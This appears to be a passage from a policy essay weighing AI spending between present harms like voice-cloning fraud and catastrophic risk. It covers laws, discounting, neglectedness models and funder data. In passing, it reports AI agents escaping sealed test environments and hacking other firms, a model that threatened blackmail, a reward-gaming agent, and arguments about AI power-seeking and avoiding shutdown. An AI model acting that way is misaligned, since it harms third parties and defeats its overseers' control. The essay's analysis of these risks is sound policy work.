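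| Yearly independent audits (Illinois) | Partly kept | The auditors' skill and independence last longer than their checklist |
| Published safety frameworks (California, New York, Illinois) | Partly kept | Companies have to revise them, but may do so as a formality |
| Technical standards for high-risk AI (EU) | Mostly lost | They describe how engineers build and test present systems |
| Threshold of 10^26 training operations (Illinois) | Almost entirely lost | Developers will need far less computation for the same ability |

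The law's threshold is a technical detail that could become badly outdated. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including computation used for later modifications. Suppose, conservatively, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every two years. By 2045 a developer could match the abilities of a model at the threshold with about one seven-hundredth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model.

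That doesn't make the threshold a mistake. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, a company needs to know today whether the law applies to it, and that is easier to tell from a number than from a phrase like "highly capable". A sensible legislator would let an agency change the number without a new law. New York's office will at least recommend changes to the RAISE Act, and Illinois's agency must suggest updates every year from 2029.

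Capacity also declines over time. Researchers leave, often for companies that pay more, and a later government may lose interest. The UK institute has already changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, and its pages now place it in the Cabinet Office. If a researcher costs £200,000 a year with computing and support, an invented but plausible figure, a team of 30 costs £6 million a year, or £114 million over the 19 years to 2045. A team that spends those years waiting for transformative AI will also be out of practice. This decline and expense are probably the best argument for delay that still holds once capacity is distinguished from detail.

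### One office for both problems

The team can start now on the harm AI is already causing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that when the UK institute opened, its remit ran "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Testing for both kinds of risk takes much of the same skill. To find out whether a model will write a convincing scam message, a tester has to design prompts, run them many times and check that the model isn't behaving well only because it has detected the test. Testing whether a model would evade its developer's controls takes the same care, although the two tasks can compete for the same staff.

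Incident reports can serve both purposes too. Spangler mentions several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A prompt, honest report would help a hacked company, which faces a present harm, close the security hole. It would also help people worried about catastrophe learn how the agent got out and whether it hid what it was doing.

The new American laws don't go that far. In Illinois, a "critical safety incident" has to involve something like death or injury after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A pensioner's loss of £20,000 to a voice-cloning scam would fall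 far below that threshold, and some of the cases of escaped agents might not qualify either.

Widening the duty would cost much less than founding a second office, since the first already has a secure way to receive reports, confidentiality rules and people to read them. New York's office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so its staff have colleagues who deal with fraud at banks and insurers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Sometimes a government can skip the agreement stage. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential AI safety reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

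Hanson's small group of watchers would also need an office like this, because they can only watch what companies disclose. If nobody has to report a model that deceives its developer, the ministry may never get the warning it was waiting for before spending its reserve. So even a ministry that accepts Hanson's argument and saves its catastrophe budget until 2038 should first pay for incident reporting and a few good testers. If it moved as fast as New York, it would have both by the end of 2028.

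## How much a later date reduces the weight of a catastrophe

A ministry that has hired its testers and set up incident reporting still has to divide most of its budget. It might judge that a catastrophe in 2045 deserves less of that money than one in 2032. How much less depends on why it discounts later harm, and people use "discounting" to mean at least four different things.

### Four reasons to count later harm for less

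An official might care less about harm just because it comes later, which economists call *pure time preference*. Or the official might expect later people to be richer, so that losing a pound will hurt them less. Another disaster, such as a nuclear war, might also kill everyone before advanced AI can harm them. And the later date might make the AI catastrophe less likely, for instance because researchers have longer to prevent it.

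Each reason has its own formula. In the table, *t* is the delay in years.

| Reason | Multiply the weight by | Example with a 13-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Later harm matters less in itself | 1/(1 + δ)^t, where δ is the yearly rate of time preference | δ = 1% leaves 88% |
| Later people are richer | 1/(1 + ηg)^t, where g is income growth and η is how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer | g = 2% and η = 1 leave 77% |
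| Something else strikes first | (1 − h)^t, where h is the yearly chance of another disaster | A 20% chance per century leaves 97% |
| The catastrophe is less likely | new probability ÷ old probability | A fall from 20% to 15% leaves 75% |

Economists usually add the rates for time preference and growth to get a single discount rate, δ + ηg, using the Ramsey equation. With the figures above, this rate is 3% a year.

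The part of the discount rate that accounts for economic growth applies to money, and a ministry can easily misapply it to deaths. A rich person misses a lost pound less than a poor person does, but doesn't mind dying any less. People tend to pay more for safety as they get richer, so a ministry that discounts deaths in 2045 because the victims will be richer should also raise the value it puts on each life. The two adjustments may roughly cancel out.

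It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. If the advisers have already lowered the probability of catastrophe, the ministry shouldn't then choose a higher discount rate on the grounds that the catastrophe may never happen.

### Is it right to care less about later harm?

Pure time preference is the only one of these reasons that many philosophers reject outright. In the best-known rejection, *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the injury is as bad as it would have been the next day. Parfit thought that people who discount the future for some other reason, such as uncertainty or growing wealth, should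 argue from that reason directly, because its strength won't always increase steadily with time.

A zero rate of time preference can require very high saving. Under Ramsey's rule, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The economist Kenneth Arrow later saw such demands as a reason to allow some time preference, since morality may permit people to give their own lives some priority over their descendants'.

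*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) describes two other, competing defences of discounting by governments. One is that a democracy should discount the future as its citizens do in their private decisions. The other is that public investments should earn as much as private ones, so the market should set the rate. The market argument is a good reason to compare spending on prevention with investing the money in a fund, but it doesn't make a death in 2045 any less bad. The democratic argument is stronger, though children who will be adults in 2045 have no vote on how much their later lives should count.

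Ramsey may not have followed his own rule in private, since he seemed to discount the far future in an earlier after-dinner talk to a Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report a suggestion from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that Ramsey was giving his personal rate in the talk and a public rate in the paper. That distinction seems sensible for officials too, since personally caring more about next week than about 2045 doesn't entitle them to make policy on that basis.

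Most of this dispute concerns remote generations, and it matters much less over 13 years. One defence of time preference is that we have weaker ties with distant descendants, but this is no reason to discount the claims of someone who is ten today and would die in 2045 at 29.

### What thirteen years does to the numbers

Official discount rates vary. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3% a year, while the office that oversees federal regulation tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. The table also includes Ramsey's much lower illustrative rate of about 0.75%, at which an enjoyment counts for roughly half as much if it comes a century later.

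| Yearly rate | Weight left after 13 years | Delay that leaves a tenth | Delay that leaves a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 91% | 308 years | 616 years |
| 2% | 77% | 116 years | 233 years |
| 3% | 68% | 78 years | 156 years |
| 7% | 41% | 34 years | 68 years |

The ministry would need a discount rate of about 42% a year to cut the catastrophe's weight to a hundredth over 13 years, and nobody uses a rate that high for a health service or a flood defence.

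Moving the date from 2032 to 2045 can reverse a decision only if it was close. If prevention did 1.2 times as much good per pound as fraud work under the 2032 date, any of the three official rates would put fraud work ahead under the 2045 date. If prevention did 100 times as much good, it would still do 41 times as much at a 7% rate.

Even these figures exaggerate the effect, because they treat the whole forecast as if it had moved by 13 years. The ministry's advisers still see a 16% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. If arrivals after 2045 come in 2065 on average, a discount rate of 3% a year reduces the weight of the catastrophe to about 79% of what it was, rather than 68%.

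### Does more time make the catastrophe less likely?

Discounting leaves the danger itself unchanged. A later date might also reduce the danger, which could matter more.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A *state risk*, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A *step risk* comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives later, researchers have more time to make that transition safer, but humanity is exposed to state risks for longer.

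McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent. He thought each further year of alignment research might lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those guesses, the risk would be 40% for arrival in 2032 and 27% for arrival in 2045.

The other dangers barely offset this fall. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put the combined state risk from dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids at about 0.003 percentage points a year, or 0.04 points over 13 years. The risk from new technologies such as engineered pandemics is larger, at about 8% this century, close to the 10% that Ord gives AI. McAleese concluded that hurrying superintelligence might be safer overall if these risks are large enough or growing. But his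 own figures quite clearly favour the later date, because 8% spread evenly over a century is only about one point in 13 years, and he guesses that alignment research would remove 13 points in that time.

The figures are very rough, as he says. The more serious difficulty for the ministry is that the 13 points come from research, not just the passage of time. If governments and charities respond to the later date by moving their alignment researchers to present harms, they lose part of the improvement that made the later date reassuring.

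Some things could also get worse by 2045. McAleese worries that cheaper computing will let many more organisations build a superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford a safety team. A war between great powers could wreck the cooperation that safety might require.

If the ministry accepts his guesses anyway, the chance that arrival goes badly falls by about a third. Adding a 3% discount rate leaves the catastrophe with about 46% of its earlier weight. That is a large reduction, but a concern that was ten times as important as another would still be more than four times as important.

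### Doubts that have nothing to do with the date

An official who doubts that advanced AI would try to take over at all could give prevention much less weight. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one of the main reasons to expect a takeover attempt. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek it.

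The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks little follows from this. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AI systems are likely to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks the leading arguments fall well short of establishing it.

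Some of those arguments start from cases where training went wrong. One AI agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad agrees that such mistakes happen but doubts that they will lead to AI systems that aim to disempower everyone, since language models understand human values far better than those simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible reasons.

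Other arguments are mathematical, such as a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that in certain models, for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does best by avoiding shutdown because this keeps more options open. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which values training will produce by counting possible values. A kind person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

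The GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently when it has a task to finish, as the Anthropic model that threatened blackmail did. Still, Thorstad is right that the step from blackmail to wanting control of the world needs an argument. But he shows only that the catastrophe hasn't been proved likely, and a ministry might reasonably pay to prevent even a 1% chance of one.

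Thorstad says that the relative priority of immediate and distant harms from AI is at stake, and that doubts like his may make other causes more attractive. These doubts could matter more than the new forecast. If he persuades an official to lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%, prevention keeps a tenth of its former weight, while a 13-year delay discounted at 7% a year leaves 41%. But his doubts apply just as much to AI that arrives in 2032, so an official who accepts them had a reason to move the money before the forecast changed.

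### Does the case depend on future generations?

The largest estimates of the value of preventing catastrophe count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, even if people never left Earth. Neither discounting for 13 years nor Thorstad's doubts about AI would make much difference to estimates that large.

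In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such estimates are far too high. Bostrom's figure depends on the assumption that a tiny reduction in risk can secure a future a billion years long. But to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. Preventing one disaster now doesn't secure the distant future if another is likely to follow soon.

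His paper *High risk, low reward* has a simple version of the mathematics. Suppose each century of human life has the same value *v* and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v × (1 − r)/r*

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f × v*, where *v* is the value of one century, however high the risk was. Even removing this century's risk completely therefore gains no more than one century's worth of value.

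The correction can change which programmes look most cost-effective. In one set of estimates, a $250 billion programme against biological threats would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When Thorstad allowed for a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumed that the programme could reduce the danger only in its own century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

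The usual reply is that the risk may not stay high. If humanity survives a dangerous period and then becomes very safe, its future could be enormous. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions an estimate of 10^52 future people. Even a 1% chance of reaching 10,000 safe centuries would add 100 centuries to the expected value of the future, far more than the four in the simple model. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a safe period inconclusive. AI is one of the better reasons to expect one, though, because an aligned superintelligence might be able to deal with the other dangers.

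Standard discounting formulas won't settle this because, as Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change*, they take the size of the future population as given, whereas extinction changes it. How bad it is that people never come to exist is a separate question, which the ministry can't answer by choosing a discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would reduce by at least 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. Such a disaster would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so for 330 million Americans the reduction would save about 181,500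 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.

They then assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7%, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test comfortably even without counting future generations.

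A further 13-year delay would make that result depend on the discount rate. At 7% the benefit would shrink to $268 billion, less than the measures cost, but at 3% it would be $644 billion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk than 0.1, and with that estimate the measures would be worthwhile even at 7%.

Their argument doesn't show that the AI spending pays for itself, because safety research and AI governance account for at most $10 billion of the total cost and most of the rest goes on pandemics. Passing a cost-benefit test also shows only that something is worth doing, not that it should come first, and fraud prevention might pass the same test by a wider margin.

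### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

Counting only people who are alive now doesn't always favour caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only these people and often finds that they should accept a high risk to get superintelligence sooner. He compares them to a patient with serious heart disease considering dangerous surgery, because waiting is also dangerous for them, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

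His simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, on the assumption that it would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy whenever

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom works out the best delay as

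*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

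A median of 2045 is therefore partly bad news for the ministry. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 800 million people will die in the 13 years after 2032, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have saved many of them.

With discounting at 3% a year, the promised 1,400 years count as only about 33 and the 40 ordinary years as about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. The same rate takes a third off the weight of a catastrophe 13 years away, but far more off the centuries of extra life that are supposed to justify risking one. Bostrom notes that the effect can reverse if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, because impatient people will want to reach it sooner.

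Alignment research is still valuable on this view. In his simplest model, each percentage point that safety work takes off the risk adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive. Someone who accepts his numbers should be eager to fund the research, even if they are reluctant to wait for it. He suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly, because researchers could then study the real system. He says, though, that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

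### When a pound does more good against present harms

The ministry can now put the pieces together. Its next pound should go to present harms if

*b > p × e × L/(1 + r)^t*

The left side, *b*, is the value of the harm that a pound prevents today. On the right, *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe, *e* is the share of that chance a pound removes, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the catastrophe. A later date raises *t* and may lower *p*. It may also change *e*, which depends on how much others are already spending and on whether the work could wait.

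Suppose a pound spent on fraud prevention saves people £3. For the catastrophe, the ministry counts only the deaths of 70 million people in Britain. It values each at £2 million, for a total loss of £140 trillion, and discounts at 3%. It also accepts McAleese's guesses, which put the risk lower in 2045, so a programme that removes a given share of the risk removes less in absolute terms then. The table shows what each pound of a £10 million programme to reduce the risk is worth.

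| If AI arrives in 2032, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by | Value per £1, arrival in 2032 | Value per £1, arrival in 2045 | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £117 | £54 | Prevention at either date |
| 1 in 1 million | £11.70 | £5.40 | Prevention at either date |
| 1 in 2.5 million | £4.70 | £2.20 | Prevention for 2032, fraud for 2045 |
| 1 in 10 million | £1.20 | 54p | Fraud at either date |

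The later date changes the answer only if £10 million reduces the chance of catastrophe by between about 1 in 1.8 million and 1 in 3.9 million. That is a narrow range for something so hard to measure. Shulman and Thornley's two estimates of what their own measures would achieve differ by a factor of five, while moving the date from 2032 to 2045 changes the value of prevention by a factor of about two. An official deciding where to spend the next £10 million would probably learn more from studying what that money can achieve than from another forecast.

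## Neglectedness and how to divide effort between early and late scenarios

How much £10 million can achieve against a problem depends a good deal on how much other people spend on it. If advanced AI arrives later, others have more years to contribute, which changes how much the ministry's money can achieve even if its plans stay the same.

### Why the next pound buys less

Suppose nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. The work might cost anywhere from £10 million to £10 billion, and the true figure seems equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between them. Raising total spending from £10 million to £100 million then adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from £1 billion to £10 billion adds the same amount but costs a hundred times as much.

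In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, *x*:

*chance of success = a + b × ln x*

Here *a* and *b* are constants. The gain from one more unit of effort is the slope of that curve:

*gain from one more unit = b/x*

In the example, an extra £1 million adds about 0.14 percentage points if everyone else spends £100 million in total, and a tenth of that if they spend £1 billion.

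The *x* in the formula includes all the useful effort the problem will receive before somebody needs the solution, even future funding. A problem with five researchers today isn't very neglected if governments will put five thousand on it in time. A well-funded problem may still be neglected if the deadline is close.

The rule holds only when people don't know how hard the problem is. If engineers know that a flood wall costs £50 million, the last million is worth far more than the first, because half a wall keeps out very little water.

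### Preparing for early or late arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the rule to AI safety. He counted the arrival of roughly human-level AI as early if it came within 20 years, and late if it came in 20 to 70 years. To prepare for early arrival, someone might work directly on giving AI systems the right values, but would have to guess what those systems will look like. Recruiting people into the field might be a better way to prepare for late arrival.

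A unit of work on early arrival is worth the probability of early arrival, *p*, times the relevance of today's work to it, *n*, divided by the total effort it will receive, *r*. The same goes for late arrival. Dividing one by the other gives

*value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)*

The effort ratio is inverted because each extra unit of effort is worth less when other people contribute more. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three inputs, plus a fourth that he used in another model.

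| Ratio | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late ÷ early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late ÷ early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. So work aimed at early arrival came out over three times as valuable, even though the typical colleague thought late arrival more than four times as likely. Most of that comes from the effort ratio, since only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many more people will get the chance to prepare for AI that comes in 2070.

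This direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt doubts. He built a growth model with the opposite assumption, that work leads to more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone adds 1% to all the effort so far, the total stays 1% higher however long the growth continues. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whether the total is large or small, so the deadline no longer matters. The comparison then depends on how easily someone can add that 1%, which depends on how much people have already done. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work for late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work for early arrival.

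Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other.

Longer timelines can reverse the direct model's result. If early arrival is only a twentieth as likely as late arrival, the ratio is 0.05 × 1.5 × 10 = 0.75, which favors work on late scenarios. With the other medians unchanged, the result reverses when early arrival is less than a fifteenth as likely as late arrival.

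The ministry's new forecast is far from that point. Suppose the ministry counts arrival by the end of 2030 as early and everything else as late, and takes the other medians from Oxford. Its advisers used to put the probability of early arrival at 35%, and now put it at 16%.

| Model | Early ÷ late, old forecast | Early ÷ late, new forecast | Better use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.1 | 2.9 | Early arrival |
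| Growth | 1.6 | 0.57 | Late arrival |

On these numbers, the ministry should keep its direct research focused on early arrival and focus its recruitment and training on late arrival. This seems sensible even without the numbers, since a doctoral student who starts in 2027 is unlikely to be ready by 2030.

The inputs are only guesses by a handful of colleagues, who discussed none of them except the probabilities. Combining the guesses least favourable to early work gives a ratio of about 0.12, while combining the most favourable gives about 150. Some of the guesses are also out of date. In 2015 the median colleague thought that three times as much work had gone into late arrival as into early arrival. Researchers now spend much of their time testing models that companies already sell, so late arrival may well have received less work than early arrival by now, which would strengthen the growth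 model's case for late work.

Cotton-Barratt also warns that the result depends quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success rose with the square root of effort instead, the effort ratio of 10 would count as only about 3.2. The direct model's answer would then be almost exactly 1, meaning that work on either scenario would be about equally valuable.

People may also neglect early arrival because they don't want to look silly. If someone spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening, the work will usually look like a waste in hindsight, even if it was a good bet. Cotton-Barratt thinks this deters people more than a close, concrete danger attracts them.

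### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend each year. In October 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk that treats all the money for AI safety as belonging to one funder. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest.

Research goes out of date slowly, while influence loses half its value in under three years and gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Doubling the research budget speeds up the growth of research by only 23%, so rushing is wasteful. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, a moderate amount helps a lot, and more after that adds little.

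The table gives the share of its money that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | If success is easy | Medium difficulty | If success is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Longer timelines lower the spending rate but never to zero, whereas Dickens's donors spend nothing while AGI is far enough away. The column for hard problems changes most because of the S-shaped curve. The funder has time to save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve only if AGI arrives late.

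In 2022, a median of 2030 was eight years away and a median of 2040 was 18 years away. These intervals are close to the ministry's old and new forecasts. At medium difficulty, a ministry with a £100 million fund would cut its spending from roughly £30 million a year to £12 million, which is still four times the recommended amount in Dickens's model.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". His estimate of the available money started from about $32 billion of wealth. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. In the model, a funder with much less money spends a smaller share of it.

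Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it handles research that the funder doesn't pay for, especially for people with long timelines. That is a serious gap for the ministry, because other people's work makes late arrival less neglected. The model also has only one goal, making AGI go well. The £18 million that the ministry no longer spends each year stays in the fund, and the model doesn't show whether it should go to fraud victims instead.

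### What is left to save

Cotton-Barratt's ratio gives averting a catastrophe in 2030 the same value as averting one in 2060. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, drops that assumption. If people avoid an AI takeover but a dictator then seizes control of the world, avoiding the takeover will have achieved less than it might have.

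MacAskill and Taylor imagine three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely does so first and progress then becomes extremely fast, with little outside preparation. By 2035 governments have had years to get used to AI, and American companies are still probably ahead. By 2045 China is as likely to lead as the United States, and the final stage probably goes more slowly.

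Each of them estimated how good the future would be in each scenario without a takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. They estimated that the future after 2035 would be 30–50% more valuable than the future after 2027, mostly because a small group is more likely to seize power if progress is sudden. It would also be 55–90% more valuable than the future after 2045, mostly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

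The upper end of that second range appears to contain an arithmetic error. Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting this lowers her advantage for 2035 over 2045 from about 90% to 75%.

Given these percentages, a researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage preparing for 2027 only if that work would lower the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. They advise funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2027 and slower progress might give funders time to hire large numbers of AI researchers. They tentatively favour 2045 for work on improving the future after a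 takeover has been avoided.

They also admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney compares the arguments and leans towards early dates. One of his reasons is that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain might instead prepare for late arrival, where there is still some hope. He suggests planning for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival. For the ministry that is about 2035, which is ten years before its median and also the date MacAskill and Taylor recommend to funders.

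### Bringing present harms into the comparison

All these models compare one way of preventing catastrophe with another. Cotton-Barratt deliberately makes this comparison because the benefits then share a unit, which cancels out when he divides one by the other. The units don't cancel if the alternative is protecting pensioners from voice-cloning scams. For that comparison, the ministry also has to value each outcome in a common unit and estimate how quickly returns diminish for each problem.

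Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a partial example of a common unit. An AI company can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from research on more capable models. Gan measures both options by the services that customers lose, including better services that arrive late. In one version of the model, safety research using computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. But the regulator in the model only caps the loss to customers and does not have to decide how much service a given reduction in risk is worth. The ministry made that kind of judgement when it valued lives and stolen savings in pounds.

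Returns on present harms may also diminish more slowly. People know fairly well how hard it is to refund a fraud victim, and refunding the next thousand costs about as much as refunding the previous thousand. The 1/*x* rule better describes alignment research, where nobody knows how far away success is.

The ministry's earlier comparison assumed that £10 million removes the same share of the risk whether AI arrives in 2032 or 2045. On that assumption, if the money lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a million under the 2032 date, prevention beat the £3 from fraud work at either date. Under the 1/*x* rule, however, £10 million removes a smaller share if AI arrives in 2045, because everyone else will have spent much more by then.

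| What everyone else spends from 2027 | Total by the end of 2032 | Total by the end of 2045 | Value per £1, arrival in 2032 | Value per £1, arrival in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total at either date | – | – | £11.70 | £5.40 |
| £2 billion a year | £12bn | £38bn | £11.70 | £1.70 |
| £2 billion, rising 10% a year | £15bn | £102bn | £11.70 | 81p |

With either pattern of yearly spending, the later date now reverses the decision in favor of fraud prevention. Discounting and a lower risk together only halved the value of preventing catastrophe, but crowding cuts it by a further factor of three to seven. For someone whose timelines have just lengthened, crowding is a much better reason to move money to present harms than the later date alone.

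This depends on other people continuing to spend. If every funder responded to the later date by moving to present harms, the £102 billion would never appear and prevention would be neglected again. A slowdown in AI might also directly reduce the money available, because much of it comes from people who own shares in AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft put the probability at more than 10%. Another suggested that the loss might not matter much, since money would be worth less for safety in that world.

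The calculation also assumes the direct model. If the ministry's £10 million trains people who go on to train others, the growth model applies, and the extra years of work by others don't reduce the value of the training. Prevention would then still be worth £5.40 per pound spent, more than fraud work. A later date therefore weakens the case for one more research project much more than it weakens the case for training researchers.

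### Who is spending what

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks philanthropic money for AI safety. Its figures for 2026 are expectations, last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
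| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m |
| Total | about $570m | about $1.85bn |

The totals count some money twice, because funders sometimes give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants from its "AI resilience" programme. The programme also covers AI's impact on young people, so part of the money may go to present harms.

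Even so, funding has roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for nearly half of the increase. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The foundation's largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

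Much more funding may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links a further $40 billion a year to the stock market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Chen. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post that models future giving, forecasts a jump in one year rather than steady growth over the decade. However, the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

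Companies and governments contribute too. Manifund reports that Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to British safety and security research. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from several companies and charities, has over £27 million.

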